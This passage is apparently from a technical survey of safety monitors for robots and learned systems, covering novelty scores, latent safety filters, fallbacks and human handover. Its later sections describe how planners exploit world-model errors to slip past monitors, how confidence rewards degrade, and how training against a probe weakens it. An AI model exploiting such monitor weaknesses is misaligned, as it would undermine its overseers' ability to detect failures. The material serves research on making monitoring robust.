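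These results are impressive for so little data. Only about 33 of the 100 calibration runs would have had a problem, so the number of recorded faults was probably not far above the minimum of 20. However, the test runs had the same mix of problems as the calibration runs, so the experiment doesn't show how well the monitor would work in a kind of weather missing from the calibration data.

### Letting a slower model choose the fallback

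Fallback-Safe MPC needs a fallback that suits the situation, and the right choice can depend on what the camera shows. A drone shouldn't land on a burning roof, even if it can land there accurately. Language models can often recognise such dangers, but they may take seconds to respond.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that plans for this delay. An object detector lists what the camera sees, and a small language model converts the list to a latent vector. AESOP then computes a novelty score, which in the simplest version depends on the vector's cosine similarity to the closest vector from earlier normal operation. Using the Mahalanobis distance instead made little difference. An unusual score triggers a larger language model, which decides whether to continue or which fallback to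 use. While the larger model runs, the controller follows a path that keeps every available fallback possible, usually by slowing down.

In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP always brought the drone to the landing area the language model had chosen. A version of Fallback-Safe MPC that ignored the delay succeeded in 23%, and a controller that began planning only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%. These success rates don't measure how well the language model chose. In a separate test on written descriptions of unusual scenes, GPT-4 missed 11% of the hazards when it reasoned step by step and 35% when it answered immediately.

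The simulations also allowed only 1.5 seconds for an answer. On the drone's hardware, the object detector and the small language model together took about 0.05 seconds, but GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning took 19 seconds on average. The simulated drone, flying at its average speed of 2.5 m per second, would travel 47 m in that time. AESOP's alarm threshold comes from normal scenes instead of recorded faults, so the bound on missed faults doesn't apply to it.

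*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that does its slow reasoning before any alarm. During normal flight, one model looks for possible landing sites, which takes about six seconds, and another lists possible dangers, such as high temperatures or people nearby. After an alarm, the system plans a path to a landing site, avoiding any place whose description is too close to one of these dangers in a language model's latent space. On a real drone, each safety check took 0.011 seconds and planning took 1.28 seconds.

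How well these distances identify dangerous scenes depends heavily on the language model. On data from ANYmal, a four-legged robot exploring a room under construction, balanced accuracy was 0.90 with one model's latent space and 0.66 with another's. Asking a reasoning model directly gave a balanced accuracy of 0.64 to 0.87.

FORTRESS solves a different problem from Fallback-Safe MPC because its fallback still relies on cameras and object detectors. In the hardware test, an external motion-capture system also supplied the drone's position. The test shows that a drone can respond quickly to a strange scene, but not that it can land safely when its own perception fails.

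A system can also check the vehicle's motion directly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a controller that calculates which states the vehicle could reach in the next few moments and switches to a safety controller if any of them is dangerous. This check requires no novelty score, but unless it runs inside a world model, it requires a reliable estimate of the vehicle's current state.

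### Handing over to people

A common fallback is to ask a person for help, but one event can trigger many requests at once. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic lights. The cars can treat such an intersection as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm the decision. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a spike in these requests caused a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

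Staffing for the average rate of alarms is inadequate when the alarms have a common cause. Suppose 500 cars each need 30 seconds of help once an hour, which keeps about four members of staff busy on average. If a power cut makes each car need help 20 times an hour, that number rises to about 83.

People also need time to understand a situation before they take control. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on inland vessels in which operators could need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simple scenarios. Surveys suggest that this can take minutes on merchant ships. In another experiment, operators did worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one.

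The International Maritime Organization's safety code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)*. Under the code, crew on board or ashore must be able to override the system, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships*. The code is voluntary for now, and a mandatory version is planned for January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). An earlier draft also required a ship outside its operating limits to enter a predefined fallback state and notify its operator.

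Christensen and colleagues designed a fallback to control a boat between the alarm and the operator's takeover. Their system, Semantic Lookout, marks up to 15 short paths over open water on the camera image. A model that can interpret images and text chooses one of them or keeps the boat where it is, and the operator can take over with a joystick at any time.

In one test, models chose a boat's path in 40 harbour scenes with hazards such as fires, people in the water and flags that warn of divers. At least 11 people judged which choices were acceptable in each scene. The best model made an acceptable choice in 68% of scenes, compared with 50% for always steering to starboard and 45% for always holding position. With so few scenes, the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The model described hazards better than it chose paths, and it often missed small cues such as the diver flag. In ten scenes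 with fires, the boat was on average 3.5 m farther from the fire after a minute of simulated movement, but that minute doesn't include the 16 seconds the model typically took to choose.

The researchers also ran the system five times on a real boat, with operators who took over by remote control. The sequence from alarm to takeover worked, but a person triggered each alarm by hand, so the runs didn't test a monitor. The model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, and a quick operator could already have been steering by then. A faster model took about 7 seconds and made acceptable choices in 60% of the harbour scenes.

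## Can a planner steer by the signal, and does the signal survive it?

A planner can use latent vectors before anything has gone wrong by checking where each action would lead. This requires a world model to predict the latent vector after each action. However, the world model may be wrong in the very situations that call for a warning, and a planner that searches for actions with good scores can pick ones whose scores are wrong.

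### Overriding an action before it leads to failure

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built such a check, called the latent safety filter, in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. They used it to keep a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. Their world model encodes camera images as a latent vector z and predicts the next vector z′ for any action a. A failure classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled images, is positive for safe latent vectors and negative for failures, such as Skittles on the table.

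The classifier alone is too late, because it recognises a spill only once it has happened. The filter therefore also estimates whether failure is still avoidable:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }.

V(z) is the lowest classifier score the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If V(z) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

Suppose lifting the bag quickly leads to a state with a classifier score of 0.5, from which every action ends in a spill with a score of −1. The value of that state is −1. Lifting the bag slowly leads to a state with a score of 0.6, after which the robot can keep the score at 0.4 or above, so the value of that state is 0.4. The filter allows an action if the value of the predicted next vector exceeds a margin, which was 0.3 for the Skittles. Otherwise, a learned safety policy chooses the action with the highest value. The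 filter would therefore allow the slow lift and override the quick one, whether a neural network or a human operator proposed the action.

Nobody can calculate V exactly for vectors with hundreds of coordinates, so the researchers trained a network to approximate it by trial and error inside the world model, which requires no further real spills. In a test with a simulated car, they started each trial from a recorded observation and ended it after 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data. The filter classified 97.6% of the car's states correctly as safe or doomed, compared with 98.0% for a version that used the car's exact position instead of images.

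In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter cut failures from 36% to 20% of 50 attempts. In one example, it predicted the fall as soon as the blocks began to tip, 14 steps before the classifier detected a failure. With the real Skittles, a poorly trained controller spilled some in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. A well-trained controller spilled some in 1 of 15 attempts both with and without the filter.

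The same filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two of three kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder maps the two brands to similar latent vectors, while the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. If they are right, a novelty score on the latent vector would have detected little, because the bag's motion was the unfamiliar part.

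### When the world model predicts a familiar scene

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show a more general flaw. They trained a world model on images of a car that never entered a forbidden region. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map. The latent vector for that place is typical of the training data, and the failure classifier rates it as safe, so any score computed from the predicted vector alone will miss the danger.

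Their filter, UNISafe, scores the step from one vector to the next instead. It uses five or ten small networks that each predict the next latent vector from the current vector and the action. They learn from the same data but start from different random weights, so they tend to agree where the data cover the step and to differ elsewhere. Each network outputs a bell curve, and their disagreement is

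u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each distribution),

where H is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The subtraction removes the randomness that all the networks expect, such as the bounce of a falling block. Suppose two networks predict values 0.4 apart. If each gives its prediction a standard deviation of 0.1, u is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If the standard deviation is 1, the same gap is unremarkable, and u is only 0.02.

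UNISafe sets the threshold ε for u by conformal calibration on whole trajectories. For a robot arm that played Jenga, the researchers calculated the 90th percentile of disagreement within each of 30 held-out trajectories and set ε to the 28th smallest of these values. In at least 90% of new trajectories from the same source, disagreement should then exceed ε in no more than 10% of steps. Like other thresholds calibrated on ordinary data, ε limits false alarms but not missed dangers.

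The last step is to add the disagreement to the state that the filter reasons about. The classifier score becomes

ℓ(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

with a positive constant κ. Too much disagreement now counts as a failure, even if the predicted vector looks safe. Suppose every action after the slow lift in the earlier example has a disagreement of 1.2, while ε and κ are both 1. The score for each is at most 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the value after the slow lift is also negative, and the filter overrides it. Because V looks ahead, the filter avoids not only unfamiliar steps but also states from which the robot could no longer avoid them.

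The table shows how well several scores worked for the car that had never entered the forbidden region. All the scores used thresholds calibrated on the same data.

| Score | Unsafe states passed as safe | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the latent vector | 44% | 64% |
| Density of the latent vector and action | 12% | 77% |
| Variance of the networks' predictions | 3% | 94% |
| UNISafe's disagreement | 5% | 97% |

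Including the action made the largest difference, as we would expect from the jumping car. UNISafe's more complex formula was only slightly better than plain variance, but this car's motion has little randomness for the formula to remove.

How much the uncertainty helps depends on the training data. In a second car test, Seo and colleagues used 1,000 careful trajectories that avoided danger and 50 random ones. The filter without uncertainty classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. With 500 random trajectories, the two filters were equally accurate. An engineer who can safely collect many examples of failure may not need the extra networks.

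In a harder task, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. The table shows results for 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with plain variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

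UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the filter without uncertainty, but it overrode the controller five times as often and left more attempts unfinished. Using plain variance led to slightly fewer failures than UNISafe but left many more attempts unfinished.

The most striking result comes from the real Jenga test, in which the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. It fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary latent safety filter and 8% with UNISafe. But replays don't show whether the robot could still finish its move, and a filter that froze the arm would probably have prevented every collapse. A person controlling the arm with UNISafe running could still remove and place blocks, but the researchers give no success rate.

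If even the safety policy's action has too much disagreement, a version of UNISafe halts and asks for human help.

### Networks that agree and are wrong

Disagreement reveals a lack of training data, but it can miss a change in the world that the networks' inputs don't show. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery area that had not existed during training. UNISafe's networks had all learned the old speed, so they agreed on the wrong prediction. Their disagreement was no higher inside the slippery area than outside, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Another filter, ACoFi, checks whether its estimates of V are consistent with each other. It also failed, because all the estimates came from the same wrong world model.

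Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the camera shows one step later. The error is ‖z − ẑ‖, where ẑ is the predicted latent vector and z is the one the encoder computes from the new image. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius around its next prediction and takes the lowest value of V within that radius. If V is 0.5 at the predicted vector but −0.1 somewhere inside the radius, the filter uses −0.1 and overrides the action. In the slippery area, the errors rose immediately, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

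The filter sets the radius at a percentile of the errors so far and adjusts that percentile after each error. If the target is for 20% of errors to fall outside the radius, the filter starts at the 80th percentile. Each error outside the radius raises the percentile by 4 points and each error inside lowers it by 1, so the changes cancel out when one error in five falls outside. The researchers also set a cap, based on held-out trajectories, to exclude latent vectors that are too far away to be realistic.

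The accompanying guarantee covers prediction errors, not accidents, and is weak for short tasks. Without the cap, the share of errors outside the radius over T steps is at most 20% plus 17/T, or 37% for 100 steps. With the cap and the settings for the real robot, the limit is 45% plus 17/T, and it holds with only 75% probability.

The experiments are more encouraging. A robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and the researchers replayed failed and successful throws with four filters, for 480 runs in all. When a sudden jerk threw the tomato, the adaptive filter and UNISafe both prevented many failures, while the other two mostly didn't. When the images arrived ten frames (two-thirds of a second) late, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the adaptive one. The adaptive filter took 40 milliseconds per step, about twice as long as the others but within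 the 67 milliseconds available.

In a simulated task with similar disturbances, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the arm stalled, because it treated so many states as unfamiliar. The adaptive filter completed more attempts. Its main weakness is that it reacts only to errors that have already occurred. If the first wrong prediction is about the push that topples the tower, the filter enlarges its radius only after the tower has fallen.

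### How much novelty information reaches the planner

Many planners with world models have no failure classifier. They consider many action sequences, predict the latent vector at the end of each, and choose the sequence that ends closest to the latent vector of a goal image. *ATLAS* (Fang, Yao and Cheng, 2026) tested whether the latent vectors used for this comparison still contain a signal of novelty.

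They studied LeWM, a world model whose encoder divides an image into patches, processes them and produces a planning vector of 192 numbers. At two stages, they computed a nearest-neighbour novelty score for the images the robot encountered and measured how well it predicted which of 200 attempts would fail. They compared this with the same score computed from the true positions of the objects. ATLAS is their modified version of LeWM. The table gives AUROCs.

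| Task | World model | Average of the patches | Planning vector | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | LeWM | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | ATLAS | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Moving between two rooms | LeWM | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Moving between two rooms | ATLAS | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Moving a cube | LeWM | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Moving a cube | ATLAS | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

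In LeWM, the signal is fairly strong in the patches but close to chance in the planning vector. As with feature collapse in a classifier, a better scoring formula at that layer can't fully repair the loss. LeWM's training guards against complete collapse by pushing the planning vectors towards a standard bell curve. This controls only their overall distribution, not which states lie next to each other, and Fang and colleagues blame the bell-curve constraint for the lost signal.

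ATLAS adds a penalty for changing relative distances. It computes the distance between every pair of images in a training batch, once from the patches and once from the planning vectors, and divides each set of distances by its average. If two images are 1.5 times the average distance apart in the patches but 0.5 times in the planning vectors, the pair adds (1.5 − 0.5)² = 1 to the penalty before averaging. ATLAS also replaces LeWM's method of producing a bell curve with a stricter method.

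The planner reached its goal more often with ATLAS than with LeWM: 50.8% against 45.1% of attempts with the T-shaped block, 74.0% against 58.0% between the rooms, and 50.7% against 48.1% with the cube. The stricter bell-curve method alone achieved 73.9% between the rooms, so the distance penalty wasn't necessary for the largest gain. With the T-shaped block, the distance penalty alone reached 50.3%. Each model comes from a single training run, so the smaller gains could partly reflect chance differences between runs.

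The planner never used the novelty score in these tests, so the higher success rates don't show that a planner can steer by it. The AUROCs also come from the last three steps of each attempt, when it may be too late to act. The result is still useful to an engineer choosing a layer to monitor, because the most convenient layer, the one the planner already uses, may have lost the signal.

### When safe and unsafe states share a latent vector

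A filter that can't distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one has to treat them alike, so if it must rarely miss a danger, it will also block many safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe actions are blocked.

They group similar latent vectors and actions into cells, and define the overlap as the share of safe examples whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Suppose 40 of 100 safe examples share a cell with an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse those 40 in order to refuse every unsafe example, so it refuses at least 40% of the safe examples. A filter that refuses only the cells containing unsafe examples achieves this minimum.

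The researchers tested this with a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. A randomly placed block appeared only in the camera images, while sensors gave the ball's position and speed. They compared three designs. The first reads the world model's own latent vector. In the second, the world model also learns from safety labels. The third leaves the world model unchanged and adds a separate encoder that learns only from safety labels.

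For each design, they trained a classifier and set its threshold so that it should accept at most 2% of unsafe actions. They took one unsafe action from each of 598 recorded runs and used the 11th-lowest danger score as the threshold. Sinha and colleagues used the same kind of calibration for perception faults. They also built 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other.

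| | World model's vector | World model trained with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, all kinds | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, caused by the block | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Goals the planner reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

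All three filters accept about 2% of unsafe actions, as intended. But the first has no information about the block and accepts 15% of the actions that the block makes unsafe. The 2% is an average over all dangers, most of which come from the walls, and the filter can infer wall dangers from the ball's position. The overall rate alone would make the first filter seem as safe as the third.

The separate encoder also made the filter interfere far less with the planner. Without any filter, the planner reached 72% of its goals but hit a wall in 37% of runs and the block in 11%. With the third filter, it still reached 72% of its goals, but hit a wall in only 6% of runs and the block in 1%.

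The overlap is a rough measure, partly because it depends on how many groups the latent vectors are divided into. With half as many groups, the separate encoder's overlap rose to 52–54%, and with twice as many it fell to 37%. A trained classifier can also make distinctions within a cell, which is why the first filter refused 30% of safe actions and not 96%. The scene pairs are more convincing because they don't depend on the classifier alone. In the first design, the two latent vectors of a pair were practically identical. These results come from one maze and one world model, so the advantage of a separate encoder may be smaller elsewhere.

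### Searching for a low score

The 2% limit applies to the random actions in the recorded data. A planner instead picks actions that lower a score, and this selection can make any such score unreliable. Suppose 300 plans would all end 10 cm from the goal, and the world model's predictions of that distance have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The plan that looks best will have a predicted distance of about 7 cm, but only because its error is the most favourable of the 300.

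The same thing happens to a monitor's error rate. If a monitor passes 1% of bad plans and its errors are independent, a planner that tries 300 bad plans has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) makes the general point that such errors can be rare in the training data and still dominate the result, because the search concentrates on them.

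*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measured the effect for planners that improve their plans over many rounds. In one case, the predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost in the simulator started to rise after the 11th round. In seven of the 13 tested combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. A novelty score on the predicted latent vectors offers little protection, because the planner has already selected those vectors to look like a successful approach to the goal.

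One remedy is to restrict the search to plans close to what the robot's usual controller would do, where the world model has more data, as *Back on Track* (2026) does. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, and it rules out good plans that are unusual.

Another remedy is to charge the planner for uncertainty. Researchers developed this idea for offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. MOPO, a method from 2020, trains a controller inside a learned model and replaces the reward r with

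r − λu,

where u is the estimated uncertainty of the model's prediction and λ sets its price. This discourages the controller from exploiting regions where the model is unreliable, but a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty. With λ = 0.5, a plan with a reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4 scores 8, and beats a familiar plan with a reward of 7. UNISafe would reject the first plan if an uncertainty of 4 exceeded its threshold, however high the reward.

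Seo and colleagues compared the two approaches on their block-pulling task. A controller trained with an uncertainty penalty failed in 63% of attempts, and in 95% when they varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. Adding UNISafe to the same controller lowered these rates to 26% and 36%, although 33% and 23% of attempts then remained unfinished. The penalty still helped, since a controller trained without it learned nothing meaningful.

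A strict limit still depends on an accurate uncertainty estimate. UNISafe trains its safety policy to find actions with low disagreement between networks, so training could also favour actions on which the networks wrongly agree, as they did about the slippery area. Cao and Bansal's error signal is harder to exploit this way because it depends on real images that arrive after the action.

### Using confidence as a reward

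In some work on language models, the optimisation changes the network itself. Some researchers have used reinforcement learning to train the models to be more confident, without giving them the correct answers. They hope that confidence and correctness go together, so that raising confidence will also raise correctness.

Training a model to increase its own confidence can work for a while. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) used a reward called self-certainty, which is high when the model gives some next tokens much higher probability than others. The model's reasoning improved, and its answers didn't degenerate. Rewarding low entropy, another measure of confidence, was less stable because a model can also lower its entropy by repeating itself. The main comparison of the two rewards covered only two passes through the training data.

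*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that such rewards eventually make training collapse, however carefully one tunes the settings. It compared five of these rewards, including self-certainty, on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and found that the kind of collapse depends on the reward's formula. One reward was the probability of the whole answer, the product of its tokens' probabilities. Longer answers tend to score lower on this measure (if every token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token answer scores 35% and a fifty-token answer 0.5%), so the model learned to give very short answers. Rewards based on average entropy led to repetitive padding instead.

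Confidence can stop indicating correctness even when training rewards correct answers. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked the entropy of a model's predictions at critical tokens during training. Entropy started at about 1.6 for both right and wrong answers but fell faster for the wrong ones, so by the end the model was more confident at these tokens when it was wrong. A monitor that treated high confidence there as a sign of correctness would have ranked wrong answers above right ones, although nobody had trained the model to deceive it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also warns that optimisation can detach confidence from correctness.

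These rewards come from output probabilities, so they don't show how quickly a distance in latent space would fail under the same pressure. But training a system against a monitor can weaken the monitor whatever type of score it uses, because the system may learn to change the score without changing the behaviour the score was supposed to detect.

### Recalibrating after an update

Any change to the encoder voids earlier calibrations, even if nobody has optimised against the score. The guarantee in Mootz and colleagues' study requires the encoder and score to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data, because otherwise old and new scores aren't comparable.

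If an update doubles the length of every latent vector and changes nothing else, all nearest-neighbour distances double too. If the monitor keeps its old threshold of 3.6 and compares new vectors with newly encoded training vectors, an input that used to score 2.0 now scores 4.0 and sets off a false alarm. If the monitor also keeps the old training vectors, the distances become meaningless. Results from Rainey and colleagues' radar networks suggest that real updates also rearrange the vectors, so multiplying the threshold by a constant wouldn't be enough.

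After an update, an engineer therefore has to encode the training data again and recompute any means, covariance matrices or stored neighbours. Failure classifiers, disagreement networks and estimates of V need retraining, because they take latent vectors as inputs. The engineer can set a new threshold only after these steps, using held-out data not used in the update. All of this requires the original images and sensor readings, because the old latent vectors are of no use.

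A refitted probe can recover a signal that the old probe has lost. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) trained language models with a reward based partly on their own latent vectors, and the original probe for unwanted behaviour became less reliable. A new linear probe scored 0.97 to 0.98 at every stage of training. However, this test used text the model had written before the training, so it shows that the new latent vectors still separate the old examples, but not that a probe would recognise unwanted behaviour after training, as a monitor must.

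For a robot, re-encoding old recordings may not be enough either. If the planner uses the updated encoder, it will choose different actions and encounter different states, so the old recordings will no longer represent the monitor's inputs. A separate safety encoder, like the one in the maze, avoids part of this work because updating the world model leaves the safety encoder's latent vectors unchanged. But the planner's choices still change, so the robot encounters a different mix of dangers from the one used to set the threshold.

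Switching on a filter has a similar effect without any update. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their calibration can fail if the recordings contain no recovery actions, because the filter then leads the robot into situations the calibration never covered. The engineer would have to record new runs with the filter active, set the threshold again, and check whether the new threshold changes the robot's behaviour enough to require another round.
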